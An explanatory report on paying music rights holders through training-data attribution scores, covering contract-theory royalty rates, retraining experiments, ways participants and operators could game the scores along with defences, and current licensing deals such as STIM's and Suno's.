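Measuring whole catalogs by retraining avoids these problems, but it requires each song to belong to only one catalog. Zhang and colleagues assume this in their study of catalog royalties. If a publisher owns a composition and a label owns the recording, removing one also removes the other, so retraining can't show how much of the effect belongs to each. The contract would have to set that split in advance.

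### Why a platform might prefer a fixed fee

Contracts can combine a royalty with a fixed fee, so the parties also have to decide how much of the payment should depend on the scores. Zhang and colleagues study this with a model from contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with questions such as how to pay people whose performance is hard to measure. Each owner receives

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × score × revenue

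Owners dislike unpredictable income. In the model, they value a contract at its average payment minus half their risk aversion times the variance of the payment, and they accept the contract if that value is at least as much as they could get without it.

Suppose a songwriter could earn $1,000 a month elsewhere and has a risk aversion of 2 when money is counted in thousands of dollars. The operator could offer a fixed $1,000 a month, or a contract with royalties under which the monthly payment has a standard deviation of $300. The variance is then 0.3² = 0.09, which lowers the royalty contract's value to the songwriter by 2/2 × 0.09 = 0.09, or $90. The songwriter will accept it only if the average payment is at least $1,090. The operator earns the same revenue under either contract, so royalties cost it an extra $90 a month.

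The same argument applies to any royalty that makes income less predictable. A profit-maximising platform in this model therefore always prefers a fixed fee, even if its scores are perfect.

To justify a royalty, Zhang and colleagues add a second goal, which is that payments should rise and fall with true contributions. Balancing this goal against the cost of risk gives a simple formula:

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

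The result can't go below 0 or above 100%. Informativeness is the slope of true contribution on measured score. If a catalog's score is one point higher on some tracks than on others, and its true contribution to those tracks is on average half a point higher, informativeness is 0.5. When the errors are random noise, informativeness equals S/(1 + S), where S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true contributions divided by the variance of the noise. With a risk aversion of 2, this gives:

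| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| No noise | 1 | 50% |

The rate applies to the revenue that the scores attribute to a catalog. If that revenue is $1,000 a month, the songwriter's royalty is about $24 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05 and $250 at a ratio of 1. The fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment.

The model gives good reason to pay smaller royalties when scores are noisier, but only weak support for any particular rate. Zhang and colleagues give the added goal a weight of 1, and doubling that weight would double the rates. The rates also depend on the unit of money. A songwriter's risk aversion of 2 per thousand dollars equals 0.002 per dollar, but if the operator used 0.002, all three rates in the table would hit the 100% limit.

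A different goal can also lead to a very different contract. In an extension of the model, owners can put effort into making their music more useful to the generator, and royalties reward them for it. With Zhang and colleagues' example numbers, a rate of about 98% is best for encouraging effort, while the formula above gives at most 38%. Encouraging future work is a traditional argument for royalties, but it is weaker for old catalogs, whose songs already exist. The extension also assumes that the scores are right on average.

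In the model, when every owner is offered the same contract, those who could earn most elsewhere also leave first. These are often artists with distinctive styles that the generator can't learn from anyone else.

### Retraining without each of 22 catalogs

In their experiment with 22 artist catalogs, Zhang and colleagues also measured how informative current scores are. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open on all 475 tracks and generated 200 outputs. They then fine-tuned the original model 22 more times, leaving out a different artist each time, and measured how much the loss on each output increased. They compared these increases with catalog scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK.

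| | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between scores and effects | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary correlation | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median change in score per unit of effect | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Catalogs with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.1 | 11 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogs with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two methods rank catalogs about equally badly. With a rank correlation of 0.05, a method orders about 52 of every 100 pairs of catalogs correctly. The ordinary correlations are higher, probably because the scores identify a few large effects better than they order the many small ones.

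The third row shows how the two methods' scores differ in scale. Leaving out a catalog increased the loss by 0.0042 on average. A difference of that size in the true effect corresponds to a score difference of about 33 under EK-FAC and 0.02 under D-TRAK. The scale also varies between catalogs, which distorts their shares.

An operator could correct this by calibrating the scores, which means dividing each catalog's scores by that catalog's own scale. To estimate the scale, the operator has to retrain the model without the catalog at least once, which is feasible for 22 artists but not for a service with thousands of rights holders. The estimates are also rough. For most catalogs, 200 outputs were too few to rule out a correlation of zero between scores and effects. Some catalogs' scores seemed to fall as their measured contribution rose, but this may be due to chance.

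Calibration can correct the scale of the scores but can't remove their noise. Once the scores are calibrated, a catalog's informativeness is the square of the correlation between its scores and its effects. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, about the median in this experiment, corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for a royalty at a ratio of 1, which requires a correlation of 0.71. At most one of the 22 catalogs reached that threshold with either method. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the scores provide about 10% of the benefit that perfect scores would, and that reaching 50% would take a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

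Only one catalog, of 31 classical tracks, passed the threshold, and only with D-TRAK and a risk aversion of 1 or less. EK-FAC's scores for what appears to be the same catalog went in the wrong direction. Larger catalogs had more variable effects, which makes them easier to measure. If scores improve, major labels may therefore qualify for royalties before individual songwriters do.

The measurements of the true effects may be noisy too, because Zhang and colleagues trained only one model without each catalog. They also tested these models on outputs from the full model, where almost any other model would probably do worse, even one trained on the same tracks with a different seed. This could help explain why leaving out a catalog increased the loss in 97.6% of the 4,400 cases. Retraining the full model with several seeds would show how much of the increase is noise, but is unlikely to change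 the conclusion. If seed noise had as much variance as the catalogs' real effects, correcting for it would raise a correlation of 0.22 only to 0.31.

A second experiment, on symbolic music (notes instead of audio), used LoGra and TRAK scores for 100 artists and 500 outputs. No artist reached the threshold, and the signal-to-noise ratios were about a tenth of what a royalty would require. The two methods' scores differed in scale by a factor of about 10 trillion. Deng and colleagues had tested both methods on the same generator by removing random sets of songs instead of one artist at a time, and found correlations of 0.37 and 0.41. Scores can evidently do fairly well on that standard test and still be far too noisy for paying individual artists.

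Competition may not lead to better scores. In Zhang and colleagues' model, when platforms compete for exclusive licenses, each catalog goes to the platform that measures it most precisely. A platform that has fallen behind gains nothing from improving its scores until it overtakes the leader, so it may not try.

### Do errors average out?

Supporters of these royalties can reply that payments don't require an accurate score for every track, because a monthly statement adds up thousands or millions of scores and random errors should cancel. Wang and colleagues' proposal to estimate totals from a sample of transactions depends on the same kind of averaging, and Venable's "fit-for-purpose" standard may require only accurate totals.

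Errors average out over many tracks if they are independent. Suppose a catalog should receive 1% of each track's royalties, and the measured share has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The score for one track is then nearly useless. Averaged over 10,000 tracks, the standard deviation of the error falls to 5/√10,000 = 0.05 percentage points, which is accurate enough to set a royalty.

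But errors in attribution scores are unlikely to be independent. A gradient-based method uses the same training gradients for every output, so any error in a song's gradient affects all of its scores. All the outputs also come from one model with one training seed. If the contract pays for average influence across seeds, luck with that seed counts as an error, and generating more tracks won't remove it. When the errors on any two tracks have a correlation of r, the variance of the average over T tracks is

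σ² × (r + (1 − r)/T)

where σ² is the variance of a single error. If r is only 0.1, averaging over a million tracks reduces the variance to about σ²/10. Averaging over ten tracks with independent errors would do just as well.

Bias doesn't shrink as the operator includes more tracks. If the method adds half a percentage point to the catalog's share of every track, the catalog gets 1.5% instead of 1%. Zhang and colleagues mention that a method might systematically over-credit popular creators, but they leave the effects of this bias to later work. The operator can also create bias by setting negative scores to zero on each track before adding up the scores.

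In Han and colleagues' decomposition, a work's global level is its average score over all outputs, so the more tracks the operator averages, the closer the result comes to the global level alone. In the example with three works, the specific scores cancel and work 1 gets everything. That would be reasonable if work 1's global score reflected a real contribution to every track, but if the score came from a quirk of the method, averaging would make the wrong payment look very stable. The removal tests suggest that global scores in practice reflect both real contributions and quirks of the method.

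This also limits the comparison with sampled radio plays. A collecting society can make its figures more accurate by sampling more plays, but an operator that samples more outputs does not remove any bias in how it measures attribution.

To check for bias, the operator could choose some catalogs at random, retrain the model without each of them on several seeds, and compare the measured effects over a month's outputs with the catalogs' total scores. If the scores favoured large catalogs, for instance, it could adjust the payments to all large catalogs, including those it hadn't tested. The check would also provide the kind of separate evidence that *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) recommends. That paper proposes an attribution method but warns that scores alone don't establish that anyone is entitled to compensation.

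## How participants can game the scores, and defences

The biases described so far are accidental, but some participants would profit from creating them on purpose. Rights holders gain by raising their own catalogs' scores, and the operator gains by moving credit to music that it owns or licenses cheaply. Ordinary users have no stake in the scores, but a rights holder can pose as a user and generate tracks that earn it money.

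### Copies and split catalogs

In the earlier example, the near-identical songs A and B gave the model the same ability, and under the Shapley value their owners each got $6 of the $12 royalty. If B's owner uploads a copy of B, whichever of the three songs is added first contributes the whole ability, so each song gets a third. B's owner now collects $8 and A's owner gets $4, though the model has learned nothing new from the copy. With nine versions of B, B's owner would collect 9/10 of the royalty.

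*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found the same effect in a test with a model that classifies digits. As one party added copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

Leave-one-out payments have the opposite weakness, because adding a copy reduces the effect of both versions to 0. A rival could exploit this by uploading a soundalike. If the operator divides a fixed sum, the rival's other songs then get part of the money that the original would have earned.

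An owner can also gain without copying anything, by splitting its data between accounts. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of two data sets that are useful only together, so each owner gets 1/2 of the payment. If one owner splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs all three parts, each account gets 1/3 and that owner collects 2/3. The paper proves that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also make such tricks unprofitable in all cases.

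An owner can gain by splitting its songs between names, even when songs partly replace one another. Suppose a model is worth 8 after training on one song, 12 after two, 14 after three and 15 after four. If two owners hold two songs each, each owner's Shapley value is 7.5. If one of them registers its two songs under separate names, the other owner's value falls to 7, and the two names collect 8 between them. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "shell company attack" and shows that it works on average when each extra item adds less than the one before, by a shrinking margin.

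Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for every item and add up the values in each catalog. In the example, each song gets 3.75, so both owners get 7.5 however they register their songs. But a copy counts as another song, so owners can again earn more by copying. If the operator instead treats each catalog as one unit, a copy inside the catalog earns nothing extra, but a copy registered under a second name still earns money. The operator therefore has to find copies if it pays by song, or know who is behind each account if it pays by catalog.

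### Altered files and pastiche

Some owners may try to raise the scores of the files they already have. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic demonstration. It considered a developer that periodically retrains its model on a growing dataset. For each test item, the 100 training items with the highest attribution scores earn equal payments. In most of the image experiments, the developer started with 10,000 images and then received 1,000 more, including 100 from the attacker. The attacker made only slight changes to real images.

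The attacker did not see the developer's training data, the test items, the model's parameters or any attribution scores. One attack required data similar to the developer's and knowledge of the training procedure, which the attacker used to train imitation models and then adjust its images to score well on them. The other attack required only the ability to query the developer's earlier model. The attacker changed its images to make them harder for this model to classify, because unusual items tend to have large gradients and therefore high influence scores.

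The attacker supplied about 1% of the data and would have received about 1% of the payments without cheating. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the first attack raised the attacker's share of payments to 4.8% and the second raised it to 6.3%. For ResNet-18, a larger image network, the attacks raised it to 2.1% and 1.8% respectively. Random changes of the same size made little difference. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the second attack raised the attacker's share from 0.35% to 0.92%.

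These models are far smaller than a commercial music generator, and the gains were smallest on the largest image network, so the attacks might work less well on music. The payment rule probably made the attacks more profitable, because when only the top 100 items earn anything, a slightly higher score can move an item from no payment to full payment.

A more recent attack adds synthetic data. In distributed training, participants keep their data private and send only parameter updates to a central server. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one of ten participants adds synthetic images from categories that were rare or missing in its own data. In one test, the attacker's share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, which moved it from last place to second. The model's accuracy hardly changed in that test,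 but fell by about four percentage points in another. A standard filter for unusual updates caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, compared with the 10% expected from picking a participant at random.

It's debatable whether this is cheating. The participant supplied something the model lacked, and a causal measure is supposed to reward that. But the synthetic images came from a pretrained generator, so some of the credit arguably belongs to the people whose images that generator learned from.

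*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes another attack on collaborative training, in which participants exaggerate the value of their data. It proposes Truth-Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value that resists this attack. A music operator that holds all the files and calculates the scores itself doesn't have to rely on participants' reports.

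An owner who learns which songs score well can commission or generate imitations, the musical equivalent of synthetic data. If a hit would earn $12 on its own and nine imitations each have the same effect on the model, the hit's Shapley payment falls to $1.20. Music generators make imitations cheap to produce, and a fingerprint search won't find them because they are new recordings. Payments based on resemblance are even easier to exploit, since an imitator can use a public embedding such as CLAP to compare drafts with published outputs.

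### Smoothing reported scores

In some schemes, rights holders might calculate and report their own scores. Zhang and colleagues analyze three ways to falsify these scores under the contract in their paper, which pays a fixed fee plus a royalty. Adding random noise never benefits the rights holder, because it makes income less predictable without raising average income. Adding a constant to every score benefits the rights holder unless the expected penalty is high enough. Smoothing, which moves every score closer to the average score, benefits the rights holder under any such contract with a positive royalty rate.

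In the earlier example, royalties with a standard deviation of $300 a month cost a risk-averse songwriter the equivalent of $90 a month. If the songwriter moves every score halfway to the average, the standard deviation falls to $150 and the cost to $22.50. The average payment stays the same, so the songwriter is better off by $67.50. In general, moving every score a fraction ε of the way to the average removes a share ε(2 − ε) of the cost of risk. A lower royalty rate reduces the gain but can't make it negative.

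The operator can look for scores that vary too little. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the variance of the reported scores with the variance measured when the contract began. If the scores are normally distributed, this would detect smoothing of 30% or more at least 95% of the time with 50 reports. Collecting 50 monthly reports would take over four years.

Smoothing does limited harm because it doesn't raise the operator's average payment, but it makes payments follow contributions less closely. It's also the easiest manipulation to prevent, since someone other than the payee can calculate the scores. But if the operator calculates them, payees have to trust a party with its own reasons to manipulate the scores.

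### What the operator can change

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies an attack by the party that trains the model and calculates the scores. The training data is fixed and the scores are calculated correctly, but the attacker searches for model parameters that perform almost as well as the honestly trained ones and give a chosen training item a top score. The attacker might do this in return for a share of the payment for that item.

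Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on simple image classifiers, with 50 randomly chosen items from each of three datasets. It moved between 64% and 88% of the items to first place while reducing accuracy by no more than three percentage points. Giving the chosen item more weight in training never achieved this. The attack is possible because many models perform about equally well but depend on different training items. They also prove that some items can't reach the top ranks whatever parameters the attacker chooses.

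They suggest that the trainer could provide a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed training procedure, or that an auditor could check whether the model is at a minimum of its loss. The auditor's check would be of little use for a large generator, because even honest trainers usually stop before reaching a minimum. A cryptographic proof is more promising in principle, but it wouldn't stop an operator from agreeing to a procedure that favours its own catalogues.

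Simpler methods than this attack can shift payments in a real scheme. In the earlier example with songs P and Q, changing the damping from 0 to 8 raised P's payment from $30 to $54. An operator could also try several attribution methods and keep the one that gives its own music the most credit. Choosing a training seed works too, though it costs more. If the operator's catalog gets 20% of the credit on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between seeds, training ten models and selling the one with the most favourable scores would give it an expected share of about 28%.

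To prevent this, the contract should fix the method, its settings and the payout rule before training begins. The operator should also commit to using a random seed it can't choose, such as a number from a public lottery drawn after the training data is final. These measures take little effort, but they make it harder to correct mistakes. The contract would therefore need a procedure for changing the method, which the operator couldn't carry out alone.

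Steering is harder to prevent because it doesn't falsify anything. An operator could promote styles that its own catalog covers well, or show its cheapest songs first when users search for a reference. If a track earns $100 in royalties and steering shifts 30% of the credit from outside owners to the operator's catalog, the operator keeps an extra $30. More accurate scores won't help, because the outputs do depend more on the operator's music. Rights holders could ask for equal royalty rates for all catalogs, a limit on the share that the operator's own music can earn, or a record of how often the service recommends each catalog.

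### Bulk generation by users

In streaming fraud, users, or bots posing as users, take money from a shared pool. Attribution-based payments could be exploited in a similar way if a payee opened accounts, requested tracks in the style of its own catalog and collected royalties on them. This can work even when the scores are accurate, because the catalog may have influenced every track.

Suppose 100,000 subscribers pay $10 a month, half the revenue goes to royalties, and each subscriber generates 200 tracks. A payee opens 100 extra accounts for $1,000 and generates 10,000 tracks with each. If its catalog gets 60% of the credit for these tracks, and every generated track earns the same royalty, the fake accounts earn the payee about $14,300.

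Capping the number of tracks that count per subscriber would reduce this sharply. With a cap of 300, the same accounts would earn about $450, less than they cost. Honest heavy users would still generate music above the cap, but that music would earn its contributors nothing extra.

A stronger defence is to divide each subscriber's money only among the catalogs behind that subscriber's tracks. The 100 accounts add $500 to the royalty pool, so the payee can get back at most $300 of the $1,000 it spent. The method also gives a track from a light user more weight than one from a heavy user, which some rights holders will dislike, and it doesn't prevent fraud with stolen accounts or on free services where the money comes from advertisers.

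Neither measure stops a payee from uploading generated tracks to a streaming service and playing them with bots. An attribution scheme that pays for plays on another service also depends on that service's fraud controls. Payments could instead depend on purchases, such as commercial licences, which cost more to fake than plays.

### What defences cost

Operators can prevent much of this by controlling what enters the training set. Burnat and Davidson propose grouping near-duplicates into clusters, keeping one version of each duplicate when measuring value, and calculating Shapley values for clusters instead of accounts. They tested this in a simulated market with eight data providers and a simple classifier. One provider cheated by splitting its data among three accounts or by spreading copies over extra accounts. The table shows the cheater's total payment as a multiple of what it would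 have earned honestly.

| Payment rule | Split data | Added copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal payment per item | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of accounts | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf value of accounts | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of similarity clusters | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

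Clustering removed the gain from copying but didn't reduce the gain from splitting, because the split parts don't resemble one another. Leave-one-out had good figures, but they varied a lot between runs, and rivals can wipe out one another's scores under that rule.

Clustering can also hurt honest owners, who have to share one payment if their unrelated works are wrongly merged. With a false-merge rate of 40% and equal division within clusters, the cheater earned 2.46 times its honest payment, more than with no clustering. The right similarity threshold also depends on the data. Thresholds of 0.90 or higher worked for photographs, while news articles needed 0.90 or lower. Music may be harder still, since about half of the generated stems that Kim and colleagues' version-matching search flagged as copies were not copies.

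Even with perfect clustering, the operator must decide how to divide the payment within each cluster. A, B and the copy of B would form one cluster, and dividing its payment equally among the three accounts would again give B's owner 2/3. As Burnat and Davidson point out, no one can tell from the files alone whether two accounts belong to one owner or two. The operator therefore needs identity checks, such as verified bank details or registration with a collecting society. These checks take time and reduce privacy, and owners with several legitimate companies would have to disclose how the companies are connected. A registration fee would also discourage extra accounts, but it would be hardest on songwriters with small catalogs.

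**Changing the value rule** seems to avoid the need for identity checks. The Banzhaf value averages what a work adds to every group of the other works, with equal weight for each group. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Banzhaf value resists copying when works have diminishing returns, and that the Shapley value does not. With A, B and the copy of B, each song has four possible groups of other songs, and it adds the ability only to the empty one. Each song's value is therefore 1/4, and B's owner gets 1/2 in total, the same as before copying.

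However, the three values add up to only 3/4. If the operator rescales them to pay out all the money, each song gets 1/3 and B's owner is back at 2/3. The rule resists copying in this example only if the operator leaves a quarter of the royalty undistributed. A's owner loses either way, since their share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 with rescaling and to 1/4 without it.

**Secret test outputs** are a weak defence. An operator could calculate payments from a random sample of outputs and not reveal which ones it used, which would make it harder to tailor files to the scores. But Wang and colleagues' attacks worked without access to the test items, and Yadav and colleagues' attack partly carried over to unseen items, though less well when only the highest ranks counted. Secrecy also makes payments harder for honest songwriters to check.

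**Delayed payment** gives the operator time to look for copies, linked accounts and sudden jumps in a catalog's score, and to withhold money that would be hard to recover once paid. A delay of several months matters little to a major label but may hurt a songwriter who lives on royalties. Paying most of the money promptly and holding back only unusual increases would be fairer. A cap on each catalog's share would also limit losses, but it would underpay catalogs that contribute a lot and encourage their owners to split them.

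**Spot checks by retraining** test whether removing a suspicious catalog and any near-copies changes the outputs as much as the catalog's scores predict. This could expose altered files with high scores and little real influence, but not bulk generation or successful pastiche, where the influence is real.

Because retraining is expensive, the operator could check only a few catalogs and rely on penalties to deter cheating by the rest. If cheating earns $500 a month and the operator checks one catalog in fifty each month, the penalty has to exceed $24,500 to make cheating unprofitable. Few songwriters would sign a contract with such a penalty, especially since honest owners could fail the check. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 22 catalogs, scores often differed from measured effects even though nobody was cheating. A failed check is therefore not proof of manipulation, though it can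 justify correcting a payment.

How much anyone can gain also depends on the royalty rate. At the rate of about 2.4% that Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for such noisy scores, a songwriter who doubled the revenue attributed to their catalog from $1,000 to $2,000 a month would gain only about $24 a month. The rest of the income would come from a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the scores, although owners may pad their catalogs if the fee depends on the number of songs.

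## What existing payment schemes measure and how to check them

Collecting societies and music companies have announced several royalties based on attribution, but there is little public evidence yet of music payments being calculated from attribution scores. The deals that already share money use simpler rules.

### STIM's licence and its fallback

STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, launched a licence for AI companies in 2025. The first company to use it was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose customers make covers and AI-generated songs, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*.

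The AI company pays for training and for the music its service generates, and STIM divides the two sums differently. It splits the training money equally among all works in the licence, so a songwriter with 40 of 1,000 works gets 4%. For generated music, an attribution provider such as Sureel analyses the outputs, and STIM pays the works that influenced them. Where attribution "does not provide a reliable basis", STIM pays according to how the service used the works in training. If it used them all equally, every work would earn the same and the songwriter would again get 4%, even though the licence is presented as paying for influence.

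At the launch, STIM said attribution makes revenues "auditable in real time", but in its guidance for members it calls attribution "relatively new and untested". According to the guidance, licensees must at first submit monthly analyses so that STIM can evaluate the technology. The guidance seems closer to the research evidence, but it includes no test for deciding when attribution is reliable enough, even though the division of all the output money depends on that decision.

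*Generating Music, Paying Musicians* reports that Sureel's patent describes software that learns "static attribution vectors" while the music generator trains, then uses them to calculate each training work's percentage influence on an output. The developer has to build Sureel's technology into training, so it can't cover models trained without it. Access to training is an advantage over a similarity search, but it doesn't establish that the percentages match how the output would change if the model were retrained without each work.

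Some other terms of STIM's *License for AI services* would make attribution easier to check. A provider needs a new licence whenever it retrains its model, which is sensible because scores from one training run may be a poor guide to scores from the next. The provider must also report which recordings and compositions influenced an output, and to what extent, with identifiers such as the ISWC, the standard code for a composition.

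The first version of the licence covers only works whose owners STIM asked individually. In 2026 STIM's members voted for a broader system, which took effect on 1 June. STIM now monitors the AI rights of all members who don't opt out, but it licenses a work only if the creator approves that particular work (STIM, 2026). A songwriter with forty songs could therefore license thirty of them and have a record of which thirty.

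### Sureel under Warner, and SOCAN's pilot

Warner Music Group acquired Sureel in June 2026 for an undisclosed sum (Stassen, *WMG's Sureel teams up with Symphonic to let distro company's artists track*, July 2026). Warner described Sureel's product as "AI DNA" that breaks each work into component parts and traces how AI models use them, but its announcement gave no accuracy figures.

In July, Sureel also announced a partnership with Symphonic, a distributor for independent musicians. Symphonic's clients can opt in to have Sureel track how AI systems use their music. The companies say this will let clients share in AI revenue "on transparent terms", but they announced no payments.

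SOCAN's work with Musical AI is at an earlier stage. SOCAN has approved the company as a technology partner and aims to use its reports to support rights holders in the future (SOCAN, 2026). Musical AI assesses influence on compositions and recordings separately, which could help when they have different owners. SOCAN has told its members that it is still exploring whether attribution is "accurate and reliable enough" for payment.

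The first pilot analyses publicly available AI-generated tracks. Unless SOCAN knows what the generators trained on, it can check whether the reports are plausible and repeatable, but not whether they are correct. SOCAN could check accuracy better by adding tracks from two generators with known training data, only one of which trained on a particular catalog. If Musical AI credits the catalog equally for similar tracks from both, it is measuring resemblance to the catalog rather than the effect of training on it.

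### Deals that leave the division to rights holders

Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026. It trained them on licensed Warner music and has begun adding music from BMG and from artists who work with the distributor Believe. Suno gives these partners a portion of its revenue, and they decide how to distribute it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026). Suno declined to disclose the financial terms, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Its annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February, so even a tenth would be more than $30 million a year.

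Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers (Axios, *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to*, 2026), but how they will share it is less clear. Suno also plans products built around individual artists, who can choose to take part and get paid. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports that these products had no payment structure when the models launched, and that Suno did not disclose which catalogs it had trained on or how much music they contained.

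Warner may divide the money from its Suno deal by streaming share. In *Why This Messy Suno/ WMG Deal Is Still a Big Win*, Thurlow expects Warner to follow the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, whose deals with Merlin and Kobalt pay artists who opted in according to their share of streams. Thurlow prefers this imperfect method to expensive and unproven technology. Artists can check such payments against streaming data, but the payments reward popularity with listeners rather than contribution to the generator.

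Payees may have trouble getting information even when a deal uses no scores. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal, arguing that a clause on new uses of recordings entitles session musicians to information about the AI deals and a share of the money. Complete Music Update's *Warner Music insists 'new use' clause in union agreement doesn't mean musicians* (2026) reports Warner's reply that the clause pays musicians as if they had recorded for the new use, at the rate in the agreement covering that use, and that no agreement covers AI training. Warner wants to settle this in its current negotiations with the union.

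The table compares what the organisations have made public.

| Scheme | Payment trigger | What determines shares | Who calculates them | Published accuracy evidence | Payees' audit rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIM with Sureel | Training and generated music | Equal shares for training; attribution or a fallback for outputs | Approved provider and STIM | None in STIM's descriptions | STIM gets monthly analyses; no individual right stated |
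| Sureel with Symphonic | AI use of clients' music | Sureel's attribution | Sureel, owned by Warner | None in the announcement | Not stated |
| SOCAN with Musical AI | None yet | Influence on recordings and compositions | Musical AI | None yet; the pilot is to test it | Not stated |
| Suno with Warner | Suno's revenue | Undisclosed | Warner, for its artists and songwriters | No attribution scores announced | Not stated; session musicians are suing for information |

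Of these four, only Suno has announced that it is already sharing revenue, and its deal doesn't require anyone to trace individual outputs. STIM's licence was too new to provide any examples of payments when *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* described it.

### Paying without tracing outputs

Other schemes also base payment on something easier to measure than influence. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund shares revenue with people whose images it uses for AI. Photographers can count the images they supplied, but that count doesn't show how much any image contributed to the model.

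The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* pays about $3,000 per book, whether or not the book improved the model. Kochetkov explains that the court's finding of fair use didn't cover the pirated books that Anthropic had acquired and kept. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 500,000 books. An author only needs to establish that a book is on the list and who owns the rights.

If AI companies paid a flat levy, one option in the European debate, someone would still have to divide the money. Dividing it equally per work or by streaming share could pay people whose music the companies never used. GEMA's *Two components* instead proposes charging both for training and for the value of generated content, but leaves open how to divide the money from the second charge.

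These rules avoid the errors of attribution scores by measuring something else. That may be acceptable for now, because the scores are so noisy that mostly fixed fees work better in Zhang and colleagues' model. Warner's AI deals, however, all pay on a variable basis, so its income grows with its partners' revenue, Kyncl said in March 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more*. A deal can link pay to revenue in this way without attributing outputs.

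### When payment for training replaces sales

Paying creators can also change how much of their own work they sell. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that, like Shutterstock, sells creators' works alongside content generated by AI trained on those works.

The model has two creators, one of higher quality than the other, and customers whose tastes are spread evenly between their styles. A customer values a creator's work at its quality, minus its price, minus the distance between the work and the customer's taste. An AI trained on both creators produces content that matches every taste exactly, and the quality of that content is the average of theirs if the AI had no quality of its own before this training. The platform sets one price for creators' works and another for AI content. Each creator pays a cost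 to stay on the platform and withdraws their training data if they leave.

Luo and colleagues compare two policies. Under the first, the platform pays creators a share of their own sales and nothing for training. Under the second, it also splits the same share of its AI revenue equally among the creators who allow training. The table shows the results of their formulas for one of their examples, scaled to 1,000 customers. The two creators' works have qualities worth $7 and $4, and the creators' share is 30%.

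| | Before AI | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' works | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of AI content | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the AI | – | 602 | 925 |
| Stronger creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
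| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |

The weaker creator loses every customer when the platform pays for training, even though the AI is equally good and costs the same with or without that payment. Without it, the weaker creator needs $52 in sales income to cover the cost of staying, so the platform holds the price of creators' works at $3.51 to keep the training data. Once AI revenue covers the creator's cost, the platform no longer has to protect those sales. It raises the price to $6.25, and most customers switch to the AI.

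Both creators end up with more money, and the total benefit to everyone rises by about 5%. Customers' benefit beyond the price they pay falls from $621 to $28, because the platform charges them the full value of AI content. The platform also earns less in this example, so it wouldn't choose to pay for training unless it had to. If creators' costs were high enough, it would choose to pay, because keeping creators through sales alone would require lower prices.

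The result holds when customers need moderate effort to get what they want from the AI. If that effort is high enough, the weaker creator can regain customers. With an equal split of payments, the weaker creator can stay even if their data adds little to the AI's quality. But if payment depends on that contribution, they may not earn enough to stay. An accurate attribution royalty could therefore drive out creators who would stay under a cruder rule.

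The model fits stock photography better than music. Suno doesn't sell recordings by human artists, and streaming services usually charge a subscription instead of a price per song. The closest case in music may be Spotify, which is building a paid tool for fan-made covers and remixes. A streaming service could also shift listeners towards generated music through its recommendations, but the model doesn't cover that. The model does show how a creator can come to depend entirely on a payment formula, which makes checking the formula more important.

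### Checking a royalty statement

A songwriter paid $60 for a track can't check the payment unless the operator started keeping the right records before training.

First, the operator commits to a list of training works. It calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains, and publishes that code. The operator can later prove that a song was on a list of 10 million works by revealing about 24 hashes, without disclosing the other works. It can't add or remove songs undetected, because the changed list would no longer match the published code.

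A hash identifies a file, so an MP3 and a studio master of the same recording have different hashes. Each entry should also identify the composition, the recording and their owners. The operator also needs to save its training code, settings, random seed, data order and regular checkpoints (copies of the model and its training state). For every generated track, it should log the model version, the revenue, the catalog scores and the payout rule.

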